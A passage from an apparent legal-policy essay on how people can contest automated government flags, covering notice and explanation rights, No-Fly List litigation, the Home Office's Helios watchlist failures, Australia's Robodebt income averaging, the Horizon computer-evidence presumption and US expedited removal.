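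A more basic objection is that good average accuracy does not help someone who is wrongly flagged. Suppose testing and repairs improve the benefit system in the earlier example until a prior hearing would save only two families in every 100. If the hearing still costs £90, the inequality would require it only if a wrongly suspended family would otherwise wait at least 45 months. Few people would call that fair. *Mathews* itself requires a hearing "at a meaningful time", and Ho and colleagues agree that due process also protects dignity and trust.

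Even an agency that has tested its system well and knows how many of its flags are wrong has a reason to ask Nora before acting, because testing cannot show that she drove home from Dublin.

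## Notice, reasons and the correction of records

Nora can tell HMRC that she drove home from Dublin only if she realises that HMRC wants to know how she got home. How usefully she can respond depends on whether she has learned that a flag exists, what data it is based on, or how the system got from the data to the flag.

### What a person needs to know to answer

Someone who knows only that a flag exists can object to it but can rarely rebut it. Knowing about the flag still has some value, because a traveller who is stopped at every airport may otherwise put it down to bad luck and not ask anyone to correct the record.

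The data are enough if they contain the mistake, or if the person can supply a missing fact. Someone a computer has confused with a debtor of the same name can point to a different date of birth. Once Nora knows which flight HMRC is asking about, she can send a toll receipt from the motorway north of Dublin.

Seeing the data helps a person much less when the data are all correct. Suppose a city refuses Leila, an invented applicant, a housing allowance because her fraud score is 58 and the limit is 50. It tells her that it used her three addresses in two years, her foreign bank account and her part-time job. These are all accurate, so she has nothing to correct. But if the city adds that the changes of address contributed 12 points, she can explain that she left a violent husband and stayed with friends.

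A person may also need the reasoning when the system applies a fixed rule, because the rule may be unlawful, as Colorado's Medicaid limits were. But the reasoning is of little use without the data. A published formula would not help Leila if the city had wrongly recorded five addresses and never told her.

Agencies have different reasons for withholding the data behind a flag and the method that produced it. Disclosing the 12-week threshold might help other people cheat, but disclosing Nora's flight date will not. In security cases the data can be more sensitive than the method, because a date and a place may reveal who informed on the suspect.

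### The phone contract that cost €10 a month

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice considered what an explanation of an automated decision must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment found that she could not afford it. The credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet, told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". Yet the information it sent her suggested that her credit was very good.

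An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she had not received a sufficient explanation. Vienna's city council, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had already told her enough. She went to another court, whose expert proposed giving her the data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also proposed showing her a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the calculation.

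The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied". Neither a complicated formula nor a detailed account of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. An organisation cannot use the complexity of its system as a reason to refuse an explanation. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

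That kind of explanation is short and gives people something to respond to, but an organisation can choose the example that suits it. Suppose Leila's foreign bank account added 10 points to her score. Without those points she would have scored 48, and without the 12 points for moving house she would have scored 46. The city could truthfully tell her that fewer moves would have changed the result and never mention the account. She would then miss the chance to argue that the account counts against her mainly because she is foreign. A fair explanation would mention every factor whose removal alone would have changed the result.

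The Court treated access to the data as a separate right, which lets people check that their data are correct. If the agency had sent the phone company a different credit profile from the one it described to CK, she could ask to see the profile it sent, and the agency would have to explain the difference.

Dun & Bradstreet had also relied on trade secrecy. The Court held that an organisation cannot decide for itself whether trade secrecy justifies withholding information. It must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which reviews it and decides whether the person may see all or only part of it. Austrian law generally refused access whenever it would compromise a business secret, and the Court held that the GDPR does not allow such a general rule.

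The ruling applies to public bodies as well as companies, but it concerns automated decisions, so an agency whose staff really do decide may not have to explain the system's logic under this provision. It must normally still disclose the person's data. After SCHUFA, it is harder for an agency to avoid the duty by passing a score to someone who nearly always follows it. EU or national law can restrict these rights for purposes such as security, where necessary and proportionate.

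### A right to an explanation that may not have started

Article 86 of the European Union's *EU AI Act* covers decisions that a person helps to make. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk AI system, the person affected can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right applies only if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

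Learning about the system's role could help Leila. If the housing office admits that staff refuse everyone who scores over 50, she has evidence that staff involvement was not meaningful. But Article 86 would probably not help Nora, because the travel match may not count as AI under the Act. The article also gives people an explanation only after the decision, so it does not delay the adverse action.

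It is unclear whether anyone can use the right in Article 86 yet. Under the amended timetable in the European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application*, the Act has applied generally since 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus did not postpone Chapter IX, which contains Article 86. But it postponed three sections of Chapter III until 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, the list that includes benefits and migration. Those sections include the rules for classifying systems as high-risk, according to *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a guide by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

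A claimant could argue that Article 86 refers directly to the systems in Annex III, and that lawmakers would have included it in the postponement if they had wanted to delay it. An agency could reply that a system becomes high-risk only through the classification rules, which also exempt some systems on the list. Both readings are plausible, but an agency that knows why it acted would lose little by answering requests now.

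### When the reasons are secret

In January 2005 police at San Francisco airport handcuffed Rahinah Ibrahim, a Malaysian doctoral student at Stanford who was using a wheelchair after surgery, and held her for about two hours. An FBI agent had put her on the No-Fly List by mistake after misreading a form that asked which watchlists she should be kept off. The State Department revoked her visa later that month. The agent discovered his mistake only in 2013, when her lawyers questioned him.

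Ibrahim could not have corrected this mistake just by learning that she was on the list, and even the form would not have shown her what the agent had intended. But if officials had been required to give her a reason, one of them might have asked the agent for it. A duty to give reasons can therefore expose a mistake that the person affected could not find.

The government still has a serious argument for secrecy. If it tells a member of a terrorist group that he is on a list, he can warn the others, change his plans or send someone else. If it adds that he attended a meeting in Khartoum on 4 May, he may work out which of the four people present was an informant. Officials also cannot reassure innocent people and stay silent about suspects, because people would soon realise that anyone who got no answer was a suspect.

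This is a good argument for not answering questions from anyone who is merely curious about the list. It is weaker once an airline has refused to let someone board, since that person has already learned the most important fact, which is that they are on the list. A terrorist group could also test the list by buying a ticket for one of its members. The danger to informants remains, but depends on how much detail the government gives.

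In *Latif v. Holder* (2014), federal judge Anna Brown in Oregon considered the cases of thirteen people who could not board flights. The government had a procedure for complaints but would neither confirm nor deny that a person was on the No Fly List. Brown held that this violated due process, because people who did not know the reasons for their listing could do little to correct a one-sided record. She suggested that the government could give them unclassified summaries of the reasons or show the classified reasons to lawyers with security clearance.

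Under a procedure the government revised in 2015, American citizens and permanent residents whom an airline has refused to board can apply to learn whether they are on the No-Fly List. If they are, they can ask for an unclassified summary of the reasons and reply in writing. The head of the Transportation Security Administration makes the final decision. The government may shorten the summary, or provide none, if it believes national security requires it.

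Four of the original claimants remained on the list and challenged the new procedure. In *Kashem v. Barr* (2019), the federal appeals court for the western states upheld it in their cases, although the government had withheld some of its reasons and evidence and had not given them an oral hearing. The court accepted that they had a strong interest in flying, but held that the procedure they received was adequate given the security risks.

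A summary can satisfy this procedure without giving the traveller enough detail to answer the allegation. If an innocent traveller learns that the government believes he attended a meeting on 4 May, he can produce a hospital record showing that he was in surgery that day. If the summary mentions only "contact with persons of concern", he has to guess which of his friends or relatives the government means.

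A lawyer with security clearance can read evidence omitted from the client's summary and challenge it where it is weak. Britain has used such lawyers, called special advocates, in terrorism cases, but they generally cannot discuss the case with the client once they have read the secret evidence. An advocate may therefore read that the client attended a meeting on 4 May without learning that the client was having an operation that day.

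The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held in *AF (No 3)* in 2009 that terrorism suspects under orders restricting their movements must know enough about the allegations to give their special advocates effective instructions. Competing interests cannot justify disclosing less, so the state may have to give up an order against a dangerous person to protect an informant. The court in *Kashem* did not require as much disclosure.

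Judges can also read the secret file themselves. This protects informants better than disclosure, but a judge who reads alone may miss errors in a file that looks complete. In Ibrahim's case, her lawyers discovered the agent's misunderstanding by questioning him, and it was not apparent from the form.

Even people removed from the No Fly List may never learn the reason. In *FBI v. Fikre* (2024), a US Supreme Court case, Yonas Fikre, an American citizen, alleged that FBI agents at the embassy in Sudan had told him he was on the list and offered to help remove him if he informed on members of his mosque. He refused, and alleged that the United Arab Emirates later detained him for 106 days at the FBI's request. Unable to fly home, he stayed in Sweden until 2015. The government removed him from the list in 2016, after he had sued, and argued that this ended the dispute.

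The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. The government had promised not to relist Fikre based on the information it then had, but it could still relist him if he did the same things again. *Supreme Court rules no fly list dispute can go forward* (2024) quotes Justice Gorsuch's opinion that a defendant who stops the disputed conduct has a "formidable burden" to show that it will not resume. Because Fikre did not know why he had been listed, he could not tell whether returning to his mosque would put him on the list again.

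The ruling allowed his lawsuit to continue but did not decide whether the listing was lawful. Justice Alito, joined by Justice Kavanaugh, wrote separately that the ruling did not require the government to disclose classified information to show that such a dispute was over. In August 2025, a federal appeals court relied on the ruling to revive a former airman's claim, according to Law360's *Federal Bureau of Investigation, et al., Petitioners v. Yonas Fikre*.

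### A watchlist that officers could not correct

An official who is shown proof that a record is wrong may have no means of changing it. The Home Office put its border staff in this position on 2 October 2024, when it introduced a watchlist system called Helios. Under the previous system, a dedicated team had corrected mistakes in real time. Helios used records that belonged to other teams, so its users had to ask the owner of the original data to correct them.

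The Home Office had not set up a proper way to request corrections. Staff also had instructions not to include personal information when they reported a mistake, which made it almost impossible to identify the record to correct. In the first ten days, they sent 87 requests to the old correction team, which no longer had the power to act on them. Other staff may have reported nothing because they did not know how.

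These findings come from the ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026), published with its formal reprimand on 25 November 2026. The ICO dates the Home Office's temporary reporting system to 25 October 2025, more than a year after the launch. By March 2026 staff had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed about 5,000 incorrect records. Officers were evidently good at recognising wrong records once they could report them, although the figures do not show how many mistakes they missed.

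It is much harder to say how many travellers the mistakes harmed. By February 2025 the Home Office knew of about 800 people whom officers had delayed for further checks, the Electronic Immigration Network reports in *Home Office reprimanded over data failings that risked wrongful detention*. The Home Office had also received around 500 complaints by 21 March, but it could not establish how many of the delays or complaints resulted from bad data. The ICO states in its summary that inaccurate information led to wrongful detentions, but in its more detailed account it says only that such information could have done so.

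The 800 delays therefore do not show how many false positives Helios produced, or even that there were few. An officer may delay one traveller because of a correct record and another because of a wrong one, and the two delays will look the same in a log that omits the cause. The Home Office could have produced a useful figure by asking officers to note whether each check confirmed the record. It also had not told the affected people about the problem, so they might not have known to complain about their data.

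The ICO did not need the missing figure to find that the Home Office had broken the law. Data protection law requires an organisation to take reasonable steps to keep personal data accurate and to build suitable safeguards into its systems, whether or not anyone can prove a particular detention. Pressure from a regulator may eventually improve a system, but it is too slow to help a traveller waiting at the desk. A reprimand carries no fine, and this one came more than two years after the launch. The ICO has also been slow to act on similar complaints. In November 2025 the Open Rights Group and 18 other organisations asked it to investigate the Home Office's electronic visa system, and five months later it had not decided whether to do so, according to Computer Weekly's *UK data watchdog accused of dragging feet on eVisa investigation*.

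### How a wrong record flags the same person again

Suppose an immigration clerk mistypes a passport number and so records that a traveller, Mei, overstayed a visa. The immigration database copies the record to the border system every night, and has already sent a copy to a benefits office. An officer stops Mei at Heathrow, sees the mistake and deletes the entry from the border system, but that night's update restores it. A week later the benefits office, which still has its own copy, stops her payments. The border log also shows that an officer stopped her, which may raise her risk score.

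The Home Office therefore had a sensible reason to want mistakes corrected at the source, because the next reload may undo a local correction. But the owner of the source may take weeks to act, and until then officers need a way to mark the local record as doubtful. Otherwise each officer who meets Mei has to discover the same mistake again.

A correction at the source must also reach every copy. If six systems hold the wrong record and each has a 90% chance of receiving the correction, the chance that all six receive it is 0.9^6, or about 53%. Mei's record would then have about a 47% chance of staying wrong in at least one system. This calculation assumes independent failures. If all six systems rely on the same connection, they will more often receive or miss the correction together.

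The GDPR addresses both problems. An organisation that corrects a record must tell everyone it shared the data with, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. A person who disputes a record can ask the organisation to stop using it for most purposes while checking it. This could protect Mei from a second stop, although immigration and security exemptions may limit this protection.

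In Ibrahim's case, Judge William Alsup ordered the American government to trace the agent's mistake through its records and to delete each reference to it or mark it as wrong. He wrote that damaging information can spread through government databases "like a bad credit report that will never go away". Correcting a mistake late takes a lot of work because officials have to search every system that might have copied it. A log of who received each record would make the search far easier.

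Correcting records does not help if every entry is accurate, as in Nora's file. If HMRC clears her but keeps no note of why, its next search of the same flights will flag her again. HMRC needs to record that an official has examined this absence and accepted her explanation. It is considering a safeguard for this purpose, so that it does not investigate the same absence twice.

Old mistakes can also become more harmful when an agency finds a new use for its records. *Home Office defends immigration facial recognition; groups object* (The Dispute Index, 2026) reports that Home Office documents describe using live facial recognition to find people for immigration enforcement. Kaelynn Narita of the3million, which represents EU citizens in Britain, warned that incorrect records could lead the system to flag the wrong people. Accurate face recognition would not prevent this, because the mistake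 is in the record linked to the face.

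## Who has to prove that the computer is wrong

Someone who has seen the record behind a flag may still be unable to prove the flag wrong. The outcome then depends on the burden of proof, the rule that determines who loses when the evidence doesn't settle a question of fact. In a fraud trial, the prosecution bears this burden, so the defendant is acquitted if the court remains in doubt.

An automated flag that triggers a suspension can shift the burden of proof to the claimant without any change in the law. A British agency generally has to show a reason for ending an existing benefit. An official who weighed Nora Byrne's case before acting might decide that one departure without a return proved too little, and HMRC would go on paying her. If HMRC suspends the payment first, she goes without it on the same weak evidence until she produces something better.

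How hard that is depends on what Nora has to prove. If the family had booked the flight to Spain but stayed at home because a child was ill, no document would certify that she did not fly. She could still disprove the journey by showing that she was somewhere else, for instance with a card payment at a Belfast pharmacy an hour after take-off. But if HMRC wants proof that she did not live abroad at any time in five years, the receipt covers only one of about 1,800 days, and an official can always ask about the others. The airline's boarding list would show whether she took the flight, and the state can probably get it more easily than she can.

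### How an average became a debt

Australia's Robodebt scheme required hundreds of thousands of people to provide proof that was difficult to produce. The Department of Human Services, which ran the welfare agency Centrelink, designed the scheme to recover overpayments going back to the 2010–11 tax year and began it in 2015 as a budget measure, according to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. A computer compared the annual income employers had reported to the tax office with the earnings people had declared to Centrelink. A discrepancy justified asking questions but did not prove a debt, because benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight and the tax figure could cover a whole year. If people did not supply fortnightly figures, the system spread the annual figure evenly across the period and calculated a debt from the result.

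Ruby is an invented casual worker at a stadium, and the rules in this example are simplified. Someone with no earnings gets a benefit of A$500 a fortnight. The first A$150 of earnings doesn't reduce the benefit, and each dollar above that reduces it by 50 cents. Ruby earns A$2,000 a fortnight from July to December and claims nothing. From January to June the stadium has no shifts for her, so she truthfully declares no earnings and receives A$500 in each of 13 fortnights.

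She owes nothing. But she stays on the stadium's books, so her employer reports that she earned A$26,000 over the full tax year. The system divides this by 26 and assigns her A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which she had no work:

apparent entitlement = 500 − 0.5 × (1,000 − 150) = A$75 a fortnight

apparent debt = 13 × (500 − 75) = A$5,525

A 10% penalty would bring the demand to about A$6,078. If the employer had reported that Ruby worked only from July to December, the system would have averaged her pay over those months and found no debt.

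Averaging works for people with steady earnings. Someone who claims all year and earns A$900 and A$1,100 in alternate fortnights should receive the same annual total as someone who earns A$1,000 every fortnight. The method fails when earnings rise above the level at which the benefit stops, or fall below the level at which it starts to shrink. Peter Whiteford, an expert witness to the Royal Commission, explains in *Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense* (The Conversation) that people without standard full-time hours are unlikely to have steady earnings. Students are especially exposed to this error because the academic year spans two tax years.

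Before 2015, Centrelink used tax data, and sometimes averages, but its compliance officers examined the file, spoke to the recipient and used their legal powers to get information from employers before deciding whether a debt existed. Under Robodebt, according to extracts from the Royal Commission's report published by Self-Employed Australia, the department could raise a debt from a tax figure that neither the employer nor the recipient had confirmed. Staff made about 20,000 interventions a year under the old process, while the new system started about 20,000 a week at its height.

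LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* describes how the letters told people to disprove the discrepancy or pay. Ruby might have had to find six-year-old payslips from an employer that had since closed. Bank statements were a poor substitute, because they show pay after tax and the benefit depended on pay before tax. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* points out that the department could have compelled others to produce these documents. The department also already had Ruby's fortnightly declarations. They might have been false, but the annual figure was not evidence of that, because an honest person with her pattern of work would have had the same annual figure.

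### Illegality and compensation

The law required the department to use what a person had actually earned in each fortnight. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, held in several cases that an average did not prove a debt and that Centrelink had to find the evidence. The department did not appeal, but it continued to use averages. The tribunal did not publish decisions of this kind, so few other recipients could learn of them.

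In November 2019 the Federal Court, with the government's consent, declared that a debt raised against Deanna Amato was invalid because the averaged figures could not have satisfied an official that she owed anything. The government announced that month that it would stop raising debts solely from averages, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator. When Justice Bernard Murphy approved a first settlement of A$112 million in 2021, he put the unlawful debts at A$1.76 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people, of whom about 381,000 had paid. Some may really have been overpaid, but nobody can say how many because the department never collected the evidence needed to tell.

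The Royal Commission, led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, reported in July 2023. In her preface (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), she remarked that officials seemed to have taken little interest in whether the scheme was lawful. She recommended a legal framework for automated decisions, with plain explanations and independent scrutiny of the software's rules. She also wanted to restore a six-year limit on recovering welfare debts, so that people would not have to find payslips older than that.

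Her inquiry uncovered evidence that had not been considered in the first settlement. On 23 June 2026 a federal judge approved a second settlement, worth A$548.5 million, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of it, an average of A$3,800 each. SBS puts the government's total cost at more than A$2.4 billion. Most of that appears to be the A$1.76 billion in debts the government refunded or cancelled.

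Parliament passed a law in September exempting the payments from income tests (OPAX, *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026*, 2026). The government expected people to receive their money before the end of 2026, according to AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. The lawsuit's financial backer has appealed over its own share, Caulfield (2026) reports in *Robodebt class action funder goes to appeals court over payout*. In a later case, the government invited more than 50,000 people to seek compensation for having their benefits unlawfully suspended, according to Cedar News' *50,000 people could get compensation for unlawful Centrelink suspensions* (2026).

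A less publicised reform removed part of the mismatch behind Robodebt. Since December 2020 Centrelink has counted earnings when an employer pays them, and most employers now send payroll data to the tax office every payday. An official can therefore compare Ruby's benefit with her pay for the same fortnight. This is a better remedy than a more sympathetic letter because it gives the department the pay figure it needs.

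### The presumption that computers work

English law has made computer evidence hard to dispute in criminal trials. Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 allowed computer records as evidence only if the party relying on them showed that the computer had been working properly. According to the Law Gazette, the Post Office complained that sound prosecutions might fail on this technical requirement. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, recommended repeal in 1997. Courts now presume that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025).

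The Post Office used an accounting system called Horizon, whose faults could make money appear to be missing from a branch. The self-employed branch managers, called subpostmasters, had no on-screen button to dispute a shortfall. They had to accept the figure to keep trading, and many covered it with their own money. Some signed accounts they knew did not match the cash in the till, and the Post Office then prosecuted them for false accounting. More than 900 subpostmasters were convicted between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon, according to the Law Gazette.

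The prosecution still had to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. The presumption meant only that it did not have to prove that Horizon worked unless the defendant first produced evidence of a fault. But that evidence was mainly in records held by the Post Office and its supplier, Fujitsu. Seema Misra blamed Horizon at her trial in 2010, and an expert testified for her without having seen all the data he had asked for. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* calls rebutting the presumption "unreasonably difficult bordering on oppressive".

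According to DIGIT, the government has replied that the convictions resulted from deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, which a new rule could not prevent. That is partly right. Section 69 was still in force during the earliest Horizon prosecutions, and a prosecutor could satisfy it with a signed certificate. The Law Commission also thought the section missed the most common cause of error, wrong data entered into a working machine. But a prosecutor who has to show that software is reliable must at least ask the supplier about known faults, and would find it harder to claim later that nobody had checked.

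Parliament quashed many of the convictions in 2024 through a special Act, described in Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), but the presumption has lasted longer. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on it in January 2025 but had proposed no legislation by February 2026. That month, members of the House of Lords tried to bring back a test like section 69, according to Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). In March they proposed a milder version, which would have let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge, and required them to be satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. Lord Arbuthnot told the House that France, Germany and India were all stricter than England and that their criminal courts still functioned, according to Parallel Parliament.

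The sponsors withdrew the amendment because the minister preferred to change the rules of criminal procedure. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, approved a draft for ministers to discuss with the peers, but warned of "potentially severe consequences" if every case required proof that a computer had worked, according to its *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026). Its concern is reasonable, since a speeding or shoplifting case can depend on several computers that nobody doubts. The draft concerned hearsay from computers, but *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, made on 29 June, left the part on hearsay unchanged. Changing the procedure rules would in any case leave the presumption in place.

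Little of this applies to Nora. Rules of criminal evidence do not bind an official who stops a benefit, and British tribunals can consider evidence that a criminal court would exclude. Lord Arbuthnot asked the minister to look at civil procedure as well, which would cover judicial review. But officials can trust a computer too much even without a legal presumption that it works, and the presumption concerns only whether the computer worked. The Home Office's computer reported Nora's flight accurately, and Robodebt's software divided correctly by 26. In both cases the error was in what officials inferred from the result, so proof that the computer worked properly would have changed nothing. The presumption matters to someone in Nora's position mainly if the agency later prosecutes her for fraud.

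### Who can find the facts more easily

One argument for placing the burden on citizens is that they know their own circumstances better than the agency does. Nora knows where she lives, and HMRC can only infer it. People who receive benefits also have a duty to report changes, and someone who breaks that duty should not gain from the agency's inability to reconstruct the past. An agency that had to prove every absence would sometimes keep paying a family in Spain because it could not get Spanish records. Anyone who makes a new claim has to show that they qualify, so it may seem odd to ask less of them a year later.

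On the other side, the state chose the data and the rule that produced the flag. It can test both on thousands of cases, whereas Nora sees only her own. It can also often compel employers or banks to supply records. The burden of proof also affects how carefully an agency works. When recipients have to disprove flags, they do the investigating in their own time, and none of that work appears in the agency's budget. Requiring the agency to prove its case makes the investigation its own expense, which gives it a reason to produce fewer bad flags.

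Missing evidence will hurt someone whether the agency or the family has the burden of proof. Suppose an agency flags 100 families, 60 of them eligible, and 15 of the eligible families cannot find the documents it wants. The agency cannot prove that 10 of the 40 ineligible families are ineligible. If the agency has the burden, those 10 families keep money they should not have, whereas if the families have it, 15 lose money they are owed. Few people would choose the second result when the payments are small and regular, though they might if each mistaken payment were worth millions.

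The House of Lords divided the work of finding facts more sensibly in *Kerr* (2004). A man claimed help with the cost of his brother's funeral, and his entitlement could depend on whether other relatives were receiving benefits. He had lost touch with them and did not know, but the department could have checked its own records. Lady Hale described deciding benefit claims as a cooperative investigation, in which claimants supply what they can and the department finds what it can find more easily. Because the department had not made the enquiries, it could not refuse his claim over the missing information.

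This approach assigns the burden of proof for a flag one fact at a time. Ruby's employer had records of her fortnightly pay and the department could demand them, so the department should have proved what she was paid. Only Nora can explain that she drove home from Dublin, so HMRC can fairly expect her to say so. Once she has, HMRC can check her payroll record more easily than she can assemble a file of receipts. The duty to report changes does not change this division, because she can have broken that duty only if something changed.

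### What silence proves

People who do not answer are the hardest cases, because a cooperative investigation needs their participation. Silence can be evidence of ineligibility, but its strength depends on how much more often ineligible people fail to reply than eligible people do. Suppose 40 of 100 flagged families have moved abroad and are no longer eligible, and 80% of them ignore the letter. If 30% of the 60 eligible families also ignore it, the silent group contains 32 ineligible families and 18 eligible ones. Silence therefore raises the chance that a family is ineligible from 40% to 64%, but 36% of the silent families are still entitled to their money.

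If honest and dishonest people ignored the letter equally often, a missing reply would not help tell them apart. Robodebt was closer to this situation. Many of the people it flagged had left the benefit system years earlier and changed address, so an honest former student was about as likely to miss a letter as a dishonest one. Likewise, a voter who doesn't answer a request for proof of citizenship may be a citizen who has moved.

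An agency could therefore adopt the rule that silence may justify a further step but never counts as an admission. It could try another address or phone the person, then pause a continuing payment, as HMRC now does, and look for independent evidence before ending the entitlement. This would mean some extra work on people who really have gone. The rule should be stricter for a debt about the past, because the agency loses nothing further by waiting and has no payment to pause. In Ruby's case, an average was not evidence of what she earned in March, whether or not she replied.

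### Making the agency show that its flag is reliable

Another compromise would make an agency show how reliable its system is before anyone has to respond to a flag. Draft Rule 707 of the US Federal Rules of Evidence takes this approach in court, where a party relying on a machine's output would have to show that it rested on sufficient data and reliable methods properly applied, according to the National Law Review. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) revised the draft in May and held it for further study. In Britain, PROBabLE Futures (2025), a group of academic researchers, proposed three levels of scrutiny for different types of software, with the burden on whoever relies on the output. This would avoid a full inquiry into every cash register while requiring much more evidence about a statistical score.

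Such a test would have stopped Robodebt early, because comparing a few hundred averages with real payslips would have exposed the method's errors. It would also give the people flagged a figure to cite when they contest a decision. But agencies could misuse a good result by treating average reliability as proof in an individual case.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen illustrated the difficulty with a rodeo attended by 1,000 people, of whom only 499 had paid. The chance that any given spectator sneaked in is 50.1%. A civil court decides on the balance of probabilities, so the organisers could apparently recover the ticket price from every person there, including the 499 who had bought one. Most people find that absurd, because the organisers have no evidence about any particular spectator. An agency whose flags are right 60% of the time could use the same reasoning to stop 100 payments, 40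 of them wrongly.

A flag that was right 999 times in 1,000 would be harder to dismiss, and some legal scholars would accept it as proof. Few agencies can show that their flags are anywhere near that accurate, so they still need evidence about the person before they take the money. In Ruby's case, a single request to the stadium for its fortnightly payroll would have provided that evidence.

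## Flags at the border

The department made Ruby disprove her debt, although Australian law did not require her to. At a border, the law itself usually requires foreigners to show that they qualify to enter. An officer who is left in doubt may refuse them, so even a weak flag can be enough for a refusal.

### Why travellers have fewer rights

American courts give Congress and the President very wide power over who may enter. In 1889 the Supreme Court upheld the exclusion of Chae Chan Ping, a Chinese labourer who had left California with a certificate allowing him to return. Congress had cancelled such certificates while he was at sea. The usual justification is that admitting foreigners affects security and foreign relations, so elected officials should decide the rules. But this does not explain why the officials who apply those rules should be free to get the facts wrong.

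In 1950 the Supreme Court let the government exclude Ellen Knauff, the German wife of an American soldier, on secret evidence and without a hearing. The Court wrote that "whatever the procedure authorized by Congress is, it is due process" for a foreigner refused entry. Newspapers and members of Congress took up her case, and she eventually got a hearing. The immigration appeals board found no substantial evidence against her, and she entered the country in 1951.

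People who apply from abroad face a further obstacle, because American courts seldom review a consular officer's refusal of a visa. In *Department of State v. Muñoz* (2024), an officer had refused a visa to the Salvadoran husband of an American citizen. The couple learned only through their lawsuit that the officer, relying partly on the husband's tattoos, believed he belonged to the gang MS-13, which he denied. The Supreme Court held that his wife had no constitutional right that would let her challenge the refusal.

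The justification is partly practical, since American consulates issue millions of visas a year and some refusals rest on intelligence. The European Union's experience weakens the practical argument. Its member states also handle millions of visa applications, yet they must give reasons for a refusal and allow an appeal. The Court of Justice has held that the appeal process must include access to a court.

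The law can also treat people as still outside a country when they are physically inside it. Ignatz Mezei had lived in Buffalo for about 25 years when he went to Europe. On his return the government held him on Ellis Island without a hearing, and in 1953 the Supreme Court allowed this because, in law, he had not entered the country. Without a rule like this, a traveller could gain the rights of a resident just by reaching the inspection desk. But the rule applies however much a person may have to lose. The Court later softened it, holding that permanent residents returning from short trips are entitled to due process.

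In 2020 the Court applied similar reasoning to Vijayakumar Thuraissigiam, a Sri Lankan asylum seeker whom agents had caught about 25 yards inside the country. It held that he was entitled only to the procedure Congress had provided, expedited removal.

### Expedited removal moves inland

Congress created expedited removal in 1996. Until then, every unauthorised arrival went through an immigration court, and backlogs and asylum applications were making the proceedings longer, according to the Migration Policy Institute. Under the new procedure, an officer who finds that someone lacks valid entry documents or used fraud tells them the charge and takes a sworn statement. The officer then orders their removal, which a supervisor must approve. An asylum officer should interview anyone who expresses a fear of persecution, and an immigration judge can review a refusal. At the border, removal typically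 follows a single conversation with an officer, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Make the Road New York v. Noem* (2025).

On land, officers had mostly used expedited removal at ports of entry, or within 100 miles of the border for people who had arrived in the previous 14 days. In January 2025 DHS extended it to the whole country. It now covers people without valid documents whom officials never admitted or paroled, unless they can show that they have been in the United States continuously for two years.

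Under this rule, a gap in a database can put someone at risk of removal. An officer in Chicago who finds no record of a woman's entry has learned little about how long she has been in the country, because someone who crossed unnoticed ten years ago would have no record either. The law still requires her to prove the two years "to the satisfaction of an immigration officer". She might do so with a lease or old payslips, if she knew that they mattered and could get hold of them. The ACLU's *Appellee's Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) describes how officers removed a mother and son to Mexico within a day of detaining them, although they had lived in the country for ten years.

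Judge Jia Cobb suspended the expansion on 29 August 2025. She weighed the interests as in *Mathews* and found that the procedure created too great a risk of mistakes. An appeal panel left most of her order in place in November, and in March 2026 the court refused the government's renewed request to suspend it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Make the Road New York v. Huffman*. On 23 June a different panel ruled two to one for the government in the D.C. Circuit's *Make the Road New York v. Mullin* (2026).

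All three judges on that panel thought the *Mathews* balance was the wrong test. They asked instead whether the government had given people adequate notice and a chance to object. Judge Walker, who wrote the main opinion, thought it was enough that the form states the charge and the person can respond. He reasoned that officers need not explain the two-year rule, just as prosecutors need not tell defendants which defences are available. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a defendant facing prison normally has a lawyer to explain the defences, while someone in expedited removal may be deported before finding one.

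Judge Wilkins, dissenting, objected that an officer could follow the written procedure perfectly without asking how long a person had lived in the country or mentioning that it mattered. He thought this might satisfy due process at the border but was "woefully inadequate" for people living in the interior.

Walker accepted that officers had wrongly removed some long-term residents, but attributed this to individual officers rather than the written policy. That was decisive because this kind of lawsuit can challenge only written policies. A court hearing an individual's case can consider whether the person is a foreigner, whether a removal order exists, and whether they are a permanent resident, refugee or recipient of asylum, but not whether they had been in the country for two years. Someone wrongly removed after ten years in the country may therefore have no court that can correct the mistake.

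In January 2026, during the appeal, the government disclosed that almost a year earlier it had removed the advice about asylum and the questions about fear of return from the form that officers read aloud. The November panel had relied on those questions when it let the government keep its asylum screening procedures. The Coalition for Humane Immigrant Rights (2026) brought a separate lawsuit in March over the deleted safeguards.

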